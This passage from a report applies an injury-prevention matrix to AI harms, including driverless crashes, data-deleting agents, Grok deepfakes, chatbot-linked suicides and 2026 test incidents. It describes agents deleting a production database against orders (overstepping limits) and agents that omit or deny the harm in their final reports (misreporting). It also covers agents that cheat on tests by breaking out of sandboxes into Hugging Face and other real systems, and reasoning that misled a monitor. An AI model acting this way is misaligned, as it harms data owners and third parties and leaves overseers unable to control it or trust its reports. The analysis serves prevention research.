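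Exponent says in its summary that the Cruise car may not have been able to avoid hitting her. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses figures from Exponent's own analysis to argue that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented the collision. She was then 21.5 feet away and the car was travelling at 18.4 mph. Stopping in that distance takes an average deceleration of just over half of gravity if the brakes work instantly, about 0.7 times gravity after a delay of 0.2 seconds, and more than gravity itself after 0.4 seconds. Koopman is probably right for a computer that reacts within a quarter of a second. A human driver could not have stopped in time, since Exponent puts a typical reaction to an obvious hazard at up to 1.5 seconds.

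The dragging was easier to prevent because the car only had to stay where it was. Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. It stopped because the trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

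Early news reports blamed the Cruise car alone, and Cruise's leaders concentrated on proving that the Nissan had struck first, which was true. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October, but Cruise didn't point it out. It played a video, and in several meetings a poor internet connection made the dragging hard to see. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

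Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. Cruise later agreed to pay $500,000 and entered a deferred prosecution agreement to resolve a criminal charge over a false record it had given to the federal road-safety regulator, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. An unintended injury can thus be followed by deliberate false reporting, which makes it harder for others to prevent the next injury.

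| | Host (the pedestrian) | Injury agent and vehicle (kinetic energy, the car) | Technical environment | Social environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-event** | Use a crosswalk and obey the signal (case) | Leave the carmaker's automatic braking on (test); brake to soften a crash as well as to avoid one (reasoned) | Remove a decorative path that seemed to lead across the road (reasoned) | A second operator, checks on cabin video, testing permits (case, missing) |
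| **Event** | Nothing practical | Stay stopped after a collision (case, missing) | Give remote staff a live view before the car moves again (reasoned) | A rule that remote staff must approve the move (reasoned) |
| **Post-event** | Emergency care (case, too late in Tempe) | Keep the complete crash recording (case) | Send the recording over a reliable connection (case, failed) | Tell regulators everything (case, failed) |

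In Tempe, the easiest place to act was the pre-event cell for the vehicle, because the Volvo already had a working brake. In San Francisco, it was the event cell for the vehicle, because the event began when the Nissan hit the pedestrian and everything the Cruise car did wrong came after that. A car that stays still after a collision protects the person underneath whether the first driver hit her carelessly or on purpose.

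### AI agents that delete data

In July 2025 an AI agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a customer's production database, the live copy its business relied on. The user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, and nobody had attacked the agent. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* uses a set of AI agents called ROGUE-AI to rebuild this and other reported incidents offline and test what caused the harm.

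Each replication has two versions. The incident version contains the hazard that the report blames, and the control is the same except that the hazard is gone. In the Replit case, running the agent's software tests wipes the production database in one version and a temporary database in the other. The effect of the hazard is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(harm, with the hazard) − P(harm, without the hazard)

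Current models wiped the production records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. Across 108 replications of 96 incidents, five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of incident sessions, compared with at most 1 percent of control sessions.

The paper reports reproducing the harm in 89 percent of replications, but that figure is less informative about current models, which reproduced it in 57 of the 108 replications in the main runs. Older or weaker models reproduced it in another 23, and the last 16 successes needed changes such as more turns or a missing product detail.

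Differences between replications explained 75 percent of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between models explained 2 percent. This is good evidence that a company can't make an AI agent safe just by switching to another current model. But newer models seem to have stopped making some mistakes, since only older or weaker models repeated 23 of the incidents. Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested separately on 63 replications, caused harm in 12 percent of sessions, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the other five.

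The researchers changed one element at a time to find out why the agents failed. They used the 7 to 11 replications in which each model had failed most often, so the rates below are far higher than in the main runs. The ranges cover the five models.

| Change | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85 to 98% |
| A neutral note of the same length after each tool output | 83 to 98% |
| A note that states the hazard | 58 to 82% |
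| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2 to 62% |
| The rule repeated in the user's message | 67 to 80% |
| A safe way to do the task exists, but the task doesn't mention it | 67 to 100% |
| The task names the safe way | 17 to 60% |

Interrupting the agents with a neutral note evidently didn't make them more careful, so the content of the warning mattered. They needed to learn, just as they were about to run the tests, that doing so would drop the production database. Repeating the rule was much less effective, which suggests that a code freeze written into a prompt is poor protection.

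In a second experiment, the same model chose again at the first harmful step of 208 sessions, with one thing edited. At least one edit halved the harm in 118 sessions. The most common causes were that the agent had been asked to take the harmful step (63 sessions) or had never seen the hazard (53), and some sessions had both. In another 42 sessions, the agent saw the hazard and acted anyway, and no edit helped. Of those, 37 involved the Google and DeepSeek models, so the choice of model mattered more here than the 2 percent figure suggests.

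Checks outside the model worked better than instructions to it. With tool-level checks such as allowlists, narrower credentials and spending caps, harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions across the five models, or about 4 percent. When the researchers adapted the hazard to get round the check, harm occurred in 98 of 352 sessions, or 28 percent. They wrote adapted versions for only some of the replications, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to take displacement seriously.

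Asking a simulated user to confirm each action prevented all the harm, but the OpenAI model GPT-5.6-luna then completed its task in only 7 of 27 sessions, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. Real users may also click "yes" without reading.

The simulations may overstate the risk in finished products. The researchers ran ten of the replications in two commercial coding tools, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Neither tool caused harm in nine of the ten, and in the Replit scenario both asked for permission. In every session of the tenth, both copied a set of empty placeholder files and then deleted the originals. Three sessions per replication is too few to rule out occasional failures in the other nine.

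Incidents of this kind can also be mislabelled. In a headline, one news outlet blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and concluded that human error was the cause.

| | Host (the data's owner) | Injury agent and vehicle (the destructive command, the AI agent) | Technical environment | Social environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
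| **Pre-event** | Keep backups (reasoned) | Warn the agent of the hazard and its consequence (test) | Keep production credentials out of its reach, require confirmation (test) | Name the safe way in the task, remove needless pressure (test) |
| **Event** | Interrupt the agent (reasoned, little time) | Stop at the first unexpected deletion (reasoned) | Cap how much one command can delete (reasoned) | Little |
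| **Post-event** | Restore the backup (reasoned) | Don't rely on the agent's own account (test) | Keep logs the agent can't change (reasoned) | Publish the model, prompt and earlier steps (reasoned) |

The most promising cell is the pre-event one for the technical environment. If an AI agent doesn't have the password to the live database, it can't wipe the database through a misunderstanding, and an attacker who takes control of the agent can't use it to do so either. The company can make this change without waiting for a better model.

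The post-event row deserves more attention than it usually gets, because agents' own reports of harm are unreliable. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm. An owner who trusted that message might not look for the backup until it was too late.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people. This looks like misuse, since the users wanted the images and the people in them had not consented, but a design choice also made the abuse easier. An abuser once needed a tool to make such an image and a separate place to show it. Putting a tool that can alter photographs inside a social network removes much of that effort.

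The host is the person in the photograph, who may never have used Grok. The injury agent is the image, once other people see it. The event lasts from first publication until the image stops reaching new viewers, which could take hours or years.

In the United States, the main measure against such images during the event is the Take It Down Act. As Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains, the law prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, and individuals who do so can face criminal penalties. It also requires websites and apps that host users' content to accept removal requests. A platform must take down the image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request or face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. If regulators counted each ignored request as a violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 would owe about $53 million.

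The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026. It had sent major platforms a reminder eight days earlier, according to the National Law Review. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) tells platforms to make the request process easy to find and to be ready to show that they comply. It suggests giving each request a number so that victims can track it. The agency has also opened a website for complaints about platforms that don't act.

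The duty to remove an image begins with a valid request, so how much good it does depends on how quickly the image spreads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the number of new views halves every 12 hours. If the victim takes a day to find the image and file a request, and the platform uses its full 48 hours, removal prevents only about 2 percent of the views. If the number of new views halves every month instead, removal after the same three days prevents more than 90 percent. The law is therefore likely to be much better at preventing views over the following years than at preventing a burst of views on the first day.

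The FTC (2026) describes the duty as covering "known identical copies", which may leave out cropped or altered versions. The agency also recommends hashing, which gives an image a digital fingerprint so that a platform can recognise it if it is uploaded again. Even good hashing can't recognise a new image made from the same photograph. A short deadline also gives platforms a reason to remove images before checking the requests. People could exploit this with false requests, as trolls exploited TikTok's automatic removals in Hoffmann's example.

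| | Host (the person shown) | Injury agent and vehicle (the image, the user, Grok and X) | Technical environment | Social environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-event** | Publish fewer photographs (reasoned, weak) | Refuse to sexualise real people; check the finished image (reasoned) | Little, since other image tools exist | Criminal penalties for posting (reasoned) |
| **Event** | Request removal (reasoned) | Remove the image within 48 hours (reasoned) | Share fingerprints between platforms (reasoned) | Fines for platforms that don't act (reasoned) |
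| **Post-event** | Counselling and legal help (reasoned) | Suspend the account that posted it (reasoned) | Remove it from search results (reasoned) | Complaints to the FTC, prosecution (reasoned) |

Nearly every entry here is based on reasoning rather than data, so the matrix shows who could act better than it shows how much a measure would help. The best opportunity to act seems to have been in the pre-event cell for the vehicle. The developer handles every request before anyone else sees the result, while the person in the photograph usually finds out afterwards. Some users would switch to other software, as criminals can with voice cloning, but they would lose the convenience of making and posting an image in one place.

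Sorting by intent would lead a developer to look for abusive requests. Checking the finished image could also catch sexualised pictures that the user didn't ask for or that came from an innocent but badly worded request. If published, these would harm the person shown in much the same way as pictures requested deliberately.

### Deaths after long chatbot conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, first used ChatGPT for help with homework. He died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with it. His family sued OpenAI. Their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

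OpenAI replied in a November 2025 filing that attributed his injuries, to the extent that they had any cause, to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*. The company pointed out that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI also argued in the filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

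"Misuse" here means use that breaks the rules, and the person accused of it is also the person harmed. This may matter a great deal for liability but helps little with prevention. A ban on asking about self-harm suggests that OpenAI expected some users to ask, even if it couldn't foresee what any one user would do. People who turned on the gas in British homes were not using it as the industry intended either, and changing the gas prevented such deaths without anyone having to decide whether it had been misused.

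The two sides' figures don't resolve the dispute. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged Raine mentioning suicide more than 200 times, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. A reply that urges someone to call a helpline also mentions suicide, so the 1,275 mentions include both good and bad replies. OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals to help doesn't show that the rest of the conversation was safe.

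According to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the family alleges that OpenAI had the technical ability to detect and interrupt such a crisis but did not use it. This allegation is more useful for prevention because, if it is right, the missing safeguard was a response to those flags. The family also alleges that OpenAI designed the product for emotional reliance because this would win it the market.

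| | Host (the user) | Injury agent and vehicle (harmful replies or missing help, the chatbot) | Technical environment | Social environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-event** | Treatment for earlier suicidal thoughts (reasoned) | Don't design for emotional reliance (alleged) | Age checks and parental controls on the device (reasoned) | Access to counselling, schools that notice (reasoned) |
| **Event** | Referral to a helpline (case, not enough) | Act on warning flags and bring in a person (alleged, missing) | Alert a parent or chosen contact (reasoned) | Trained staff to review urgent cases (reasoned) |
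| **Post-event** | Emergency care, support for the family (reasoned) | Correct the replies that failed (reasoned) | Preserve the chat logs (reasoned) | Lawsuits and public investigation (case) |

If the complaint is accurate about the flags, the best opportunity to act seems to have been in the event cell for the vehicle. Ending the conversation abruptly could leave someone in crisis with less support, so passing them to a trained person is probably better, though it would be expensive. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1,500 people for every million users. The company would have to decide which of them need a person immediately, and people may learn to hide how they feel if the service calls for help too readily.

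Some safeguards have improved since Raine's death. In OpenAI's own tests, undesirable replies in difficult conversations about self-harm had become much rarer by late 2025. ChatGPT also has parental controls, which OpenAI describes on a page cited in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. These controls are an active measure because a parent has to know about them and set them up. They also don't protect adults.

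More families have sued. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a lawsuit by the mother of a woman who died. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three further suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and the number of suits does not show how often chatbots contribute to a death.

Two other cases involve danger to people other than the user. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a user's account locked after his former girlfriend said he would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued. The order was temporary and didn't decide who was liable. In a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State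 University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Different teams would normally handle a stalker and a teenager in crisis, but both cases require someone to notice danger in a conversation, judge its urgency and decide whether to involve another person. A company could use the same reviewers and emergency contacts for both, though the reviewers would need training for each, because a suicidal user needs support and a violent one may need to be stopped.

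### Which cells recur

All four kinds of incident have a useful measure in the pre-event cell for the vehicle, which the developer controls. In three of them, the system could also wait for someone to check before it does more damage. Remote staff could look at the crash before the car moves, a user could confirm a deletion, and a trained person could join a conversation. A payment delay with a call-back allows a similar check for deepfake fraud.

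The same cells of the matrix recur across these cases, but each industry still has to build and test its own safeguards, since better brakes on a car don't prevent sexualised images. The weakest cells are those for the host, the person harmed, before the event. The exception is the owner of a database, who can keep a backup.

| Cell | Driverless crashes | AI agents that delete data | Sexualised images | Chatbot deaths | Recurs? |
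|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-event, vehicle** | Automatic braking | Warning of the consequence | Refusal to make the image | Safer replies | In all four |
| **Event, vehicle** | Stay stopped | Little, over in seconds | Removal within 48 hours | Bring in a person | In three |
| **Post-event, social environment** | Full disclosure to regulators | Detailed incident reports | Complaints to the FTC | Lawsuits and investigation | In all four, though the purposes differ |
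| **Pre-event, technical environment** | Road layout, minor | Separate credentials | Little | Parental controls | In two, strongest for AI agents |
| **Pre-event, host** | Use a crosswalk | Keep backups | Publish fewer photographs | Earlier treatment | Strong only for AI agents |
| **Event, technical environment** | Live view for remote staff | Cap on deletions | Shared fingerprints | Alert to a contact | In all four, but untested |
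| **Pre-event, social environment** | Supervision and permits | Safer instructions | Criminal penalties | Counselling | In all four, but penalties need intent |

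## Where the injury model fits AI badly

The Haddon matrix helped identify useful measures for all five kinds of incident, but it comes from a field that studies crashes, falls and fires. AI harms can differ from these in four ways: attackers adapt to safeguards, an AI system can take the harmful step itself, pressure inside an organisation can weaken many safeguards at once, and the worst harms may happen only once.

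### Attackers adapt and crashes don't

A guardrail that works in this year's crash test should work about as well next year because drivers aren't looking for a way past it, whereas fraudsters do look for ways past safeguards. Shah and colleagues organise Google DeepMind's defences around the adversary, which is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. They keep the two apart because the measures needed against a hostile person and a hostile AI system differ considerably.

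To guard against hostile users, a developer tests whether a model has a dangerous capability and, if it does, tries to keep those users from accessing it, for example by vetting users. Vetting does little about a hostile AI system, which already has the capability. The developer instead tries to train a model that doesn't pursue harmful goals. In case this fails, the developer also limits the model's access and supervises it closely, as an employer might with an employee who may be disloyal.

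Testing also has to change. For misuse, Shah and colleagues recommend that a separate team attack the safeguards with extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how they work, to make up for the much greater effort a real attacker may put in.

These are good reasons to have separate specialists, but monitoring and access limits appear on both lists. Even a shared monitor needs different handling for each adversary. The developer can't stop a criminal from learning from each blocked request, but has more control over what an AI system learns. Shah and colleagues warn against using a monitor's verdicts in training, because this could teach the system to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

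There is little good evidence on where offenders go after losing access to an AI tool, partly because a company that closes an account usually can't track the person behind it any longer. Tests on AI agents suggest that adaptation could matter a lot. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tool-level checks worked much less well once the researchers had adapted the hazard to get round them.

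Attackers who use AI may also adapt faster. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents in the company's cybersecurity tests reached the internet through an internal software service. Staff had rebuilt the service by 8 July 2026, and agents found a new way out the same day. No criminal was directing them, but OpenAI expects similar models to become widely available and warns of their possible use in deliberate attacks. A criminal with such agents might need only hours to get around a new safeguard.

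Displacement reduces the value of a shared measure, but it can reduce the value of a specialised one even more. In the invented example of two teams, the shared measure S stops 35 percent of deliberate losses, and it would remain the better addition to the specialised measure A until that share fell to 20 percent. That would happen if attackers succeeded elsewhere and so replaced about 43 percent of the deliberate losses S prevented, which is close to the offset after Sri Lanka's pesticide bans. If displacement were complete, S would still prevent 14 unintended losses, because nobody is trying to cause those, while A would prevent none.

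Displacement also depends on where a measure acts. A fraudster can get round one company's voice-cloning safeguard by switching products, but a call-back before payment works whichever tool produced the voice, so the fraudster has to find another victim. The first target is still better off, but a regulator would see less benefit until most companies made such calls. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly, which would help against cyberattacks whichever model the attacker used.

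The injury approach is therefore still useful, though adaptation limits it. Estimates of how well a measure works against misuse have to allow for displacement, and they go out of date faster than estimates for road guardrails.

### When the AI system takes the harmful step

Over several days in July, the agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this. According to OpenAI, the main cause was agents trying to cheat on their tests by finding the answers elsewhere. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some agents wrote that the hacking was unethical and refused to join in. OpenAI cites the incident as evidence that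 AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The models were asked to break into fictional targets and told that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left a connection open. On 30 July, Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

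By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and revised its view. It concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real, as well as pursuing the task recklessly. In one experiment, researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record, edited to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

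Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

In Google DeepMind's terms, the description of the same events had changed from something like a mistake to something like misalignment within about two months. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses AI to label news reports, describes one set of events involving OpenAI's agents as "a malfunction and misuse". But one obvious way to prevent Anthropic's incidents didn't depend on the label. The company believes that none of them would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

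Two of the matrix's terms still work in the Hugging Face case. The host is Hugging Face, and the injury agent is unauthorised access, which would have done the same damage if a human hacker had gained it. "Vehicle" fits the AI agents less well because, unlike a car, they can look for another route when someone blocks the first. Haddon's word for living carriers, "vector", is closer. Under either term, the AI agents belong in the same column, with their own entry, as a fraudster would have. Anyone who tests a measure against them has to allow for attempts to get round it.

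Both companies later checked which of their safeguards would have caught the incidents:

| Safeguard | What it mainly guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filters for hacking | People who misuse Claude | Would have blocked all three incidents tested |
| Anthropic's filters for AI agents | Dangerous actions by the agent | Would have blocked two of the three |
| Anthropic's after-the-fact review of written reasoning | Sabotage and recklessness by the model | Would have missed Mythos 5 and caught the other two |
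| OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning | Misaligned behaviour | Would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach |

The first row is good evidence for a shared intervention point, since filters meant for hostile users would have stopped harm that no user wanted. The filters were off because the company was testing how well its models could hack, and blocking hacking would have spoiled the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a newer filter for such tests that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

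The results probably overstate how well the safeguards work, because the companies already knew what had gone wrong. The third row also shows a weakness that has no equivalent in a car. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and this reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

The matrix can still be used when an AI system pursues a harmful step, but it needs an extra column that records intent. For each incident, an analyst could enter whether a person, the AI system or neither was pursuing the harmful step. The entry would be "person" for the Singapore fraud, "AI system" for the Hugging Face breach and "neither" for the deleted Replit database. Analysts also need to be able to enter "unclear" and correct entries later. Anthropic, for example, concedes that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what its models believed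 based only on what the models said.

### Harm without a neat sequence

The matrix's three phases suggest that a harm has a clear before, during and after. *System safety*, a branch of engineering that Nancy Leveson helped to found, starts instead from the interactions among people, machines and institutions. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI. One is that investigators who look for a chain of events tend to find technical faults and operator errors but overlook wider causes. Another is that a system made of reliable parts can still be unsafe. *Unsafe at any AUC* also stresses that accidents can happen when no component has failed.

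Predictive policing is an example of a harm that the matrix represents badly. A model sends police to neighbourhoods that they already patrol heavily. They make more arrests there, and the arrest records help train the next version of the model. An analyst could enter biased data in the pre-event row and unjustified arrests in the event row, but the table wouldn't show that the arrests produce more of the biased data.

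Dobbe recommends that designers set constraints, conditions that the whole system must satisfy, instead of searching for a root cause. He discusses a 2016 crash in Florida that killed a Tesla driver when neither the driver nor Autopilot braked for a lorry crossing the road. Tesla emphasised that drivers must stay engaged. The NTSB found that the design let drivers disengage for long periods and that the system couldn't identify a crossing lorry. Dobbe proposes either making such lorries detectable or restricting the vision system to situations where its errors can't be dangerous. The second option resembles Haddon's strategy of keeping a hazard apart from people, so the two approaches can lead to the same measure.

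They differ more on how an organisation loses track of a danger. In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team opened an incident the next day. The people leading that response didn't know how significant the earlier signs were. The team closed one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. The tests then resumed. These were sensible responses to an outage, but not to agents cooperating without permission. In a letter to OpenAI, US Representative Casar mentions another security alert on 27 June and criticises the company for letting the tests continue.

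The remedies fit in the social-environment column. OpenAI is clarifying which teams must respond to an alert and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But filling in the matrix beforehand would probably not have revealed that the team with the information and the people with the authority weren't talking to each other.

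*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts a method better suited to finding such gaps. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. The analyst then asks which actions, omissions or delays could be dangerous, and how they might come about. For OpenAI, such a diagram could have shown that no information flowed from the first team to the people who decided whether tests could resume.

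Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three systems: sepsis warnings for premature babies, automatic insulin dosing, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that they could use it to detect hazards that build up from several separate problems and to identify who could mitigate them. The findings rest largely on the researchers' reflections on their own analyses. The findings show that the method can work for AI, but not that it prevents more harm than a simpler one.

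Pressure on an organisation is hard to confine to one column because it can weaken measures in all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has three safeguards and each fails independently 10 percent of the time. All three will fail together once in 1,000 cases. If a rushed schedule leads the company to skip all three in 5 percent of cases, it will be unprotected at least 50 times in 1,000. *Unsafe at any AUC* similarly criticises the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random.

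Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks that models learn from, faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Researchers then deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The experiment shows how haste in one department could change an AI system's behaviour. Because the bad training was concentrated, though, the results don't show how much such flaws contributed to the real incidents.

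One incident can also help cause the next. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a second unreleased model, in a separate test, exploited material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which an OpenAI model reused a credential that another lab's agent had left in public. Cleaning up after the first incident would have been a post-event measure for that incident and a pre-event measure for the second.

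External regulation has gaps too. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, and some legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. A law that applies mainly after an AI agent is released would do little for organisations the agent harms before then.

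*Unsafe at any AUC* goes further and rejects questions about risk "from AI", especially when they draw attention away from the surrounding system. That seems too strong after the 2026 incidents, where the model mattered as well as its surroundings. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

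The system-safety critique points to a limit of the matrix. The social-environment column can list pressures and remedies, but it can't show how they act on the other columns or on each other. The matrix is still useful for generating measures, as Haddon intended, but an organisation also needs to map who receives which information and who can stop the work.

### Catastrophes that happen once

Injury researchers learn by comparing many crashes, falls or poisonings. Nobody can do this for a catastrophe that has never happened. If the chance of one is constant from year to year, researchers would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 a year. Shah and colleagues accept that developers can't put off deciding how to prevent severe harms until they have observed them, and so must prepare before there is clear evidence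 of the capabilities involved.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg addressed the most extreme case in 2020, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. They ask how a disaster starts, how it reaches global scale and how it reaches everyone. *Prevention* stops it from starting, *response* stops it from becoming global, and *resilience* allows some people to survive even if it does. The probability of extinction is then:

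P(extinction) = P(starts) × P(becomes global, if it starts) × P(reaches everyone, if global)

Multiplying invented probabilities of 10, 20 and 5 percent gives 1 in 1,000. Halving any of the three halves the total, so a later defence can be worth as much as an earlier one. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three defences. Baker and Haddon similarly argued for protecting people during a crash as well as preventing it.

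The three layers of prevention, response and resilience do not quite match Haddon's three phases. Prevention corresponds to his pre-event phase, but response and resilience both act while the disaster is unfolding. Extinction has no post-event phase, because nobody is left to be treated or compensated, or to learn from what happened. A catastrophe with survivors has one, but they may have lost the hospitals, courts and other institutions that post-event measures usually depend on.

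AI could also weaken several layers at once. An AI system that has escaped its controls might interfere with the response, whereas a flood that breaks through a dyke doesn't try to disable the pumps. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's research systems, and Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor. If interference raised the chance that a disaster becomes global from 20 to 80 percent, the risk in the invented example would rise to 4 in 1,000. For this kind of disaster, a response that relies on systems the AI can't reach matters more than we would expect from each layer's average failure rate.

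Researchers can still learn from smaller events that might be early versions of a larger one. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". Failed attempts can be informative too. According to Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, the research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. A database limited to actual harm might omit this attempt, even though the attempt shows something about what the agents will try to do.

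Anthropic's search provides a denominator, which is rare for AI incidents. It found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about 4 per 100,000. The company later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents it already knew about, which involved seven runs. That is about 1.5 per 100 million, but this rate is nearly meaningless as a measure of danger because the larger search included many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The first rate is better for judging similar cybersecurity tests, though it excludes the fourth incident.

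Small events are an incomplete guide to large ones. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI discovered two newly disclosed incidents, which it rated "critical", only months after they happened, so developers may be counting warnings late. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight, so these incidents reveal little about an AI system that would do either. Anthropic's tests before release had also given no warning of behaviour this severe.

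Simulations can fill some of the gap, but the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real system. Shah and colleagues plan to keep testing their defences as AI improves, and assume that its general capabilities won't jump. If that assumption fails, the smaller incidents may come too late or look too different to help.

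This objection means that, for extinction, the post-event row is useless and the risk can't be estimated by counting past cases. For other catastrophes, the approach can only be used to find possible measures and test them on smaller events. The pre-event and event rows remain useful in both cases, but a developer would have to choose among the measures based largely on argument, simulation and near misses.

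## Who should act, and at which point

A completed Haddon matrix may list dozens of measures, but few organisations can afford all of them, and the table gives no help in choosing. In 1998 Runyan added a third dimension for this purpose. Planners judge every measure in the matrix against a set of criteria, and Runyan suggested seven:

- *Effectiveness*: how well the measure works in practice.
- *Cost*: what it costs, who pays, and what it would cost to do nothing.
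- *Freedom*: whose choices it restricts.
- *Equity*: whether it treats everyone alike, or gives more help to people at greater risk.
- *Stigma*: whether it marks people out, as when children have to identify themselves as poor to get a free bicycle helmet.
- *Preferences*: whether the people affected want it.
- *Feasibility*: whether the technology, political support, money and staff exist.

Planners decide how much each criterion counts before they compare measures. Runyan advised leaving feasibility until last, because a measure that seems impossible may become possible once enough people want it. In one of her examples, house fires started by cigarettes, firefighters could install smoke detectors in homes whose occupants prove that they have low incomes, or the law could require cigarettes that put themselves out. A planner who compared only the number of lives saved would miss that the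 detectors cost taxpayers money and may embarrass the people they protect, whereas the cigarette rule restricts manufacturers.

Researchers can adapt the list. *Preventing overdoses involving stimulants*, a study protocol from 2024, uses a matrix whose third dimension includes cost, feasibility, acceptability, equity and timeline. Planners who want a number can multiply each rating by the weight of its criterion and add up the results:

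total = Σ (weight × rating)

### Three fraud measures scored

The table scores three measures against payment fraud from 0 (poor) to 3 (good). The first is a rule that voice-cloning products must check the speaker's consent. The second is a one-day hold on the first payment to a new account, with a notice to a second person. The third is a rule that banks must reimburse victims, as in Britain. The ratings are rough judgements, and another panel could reasonably choose different ones.

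| | Consent check | Payment hold | Reimbursement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effectiveness** | 1: criminals can switch products | 2: works if someone checks in time | 1: prevents fraud only indirectly |
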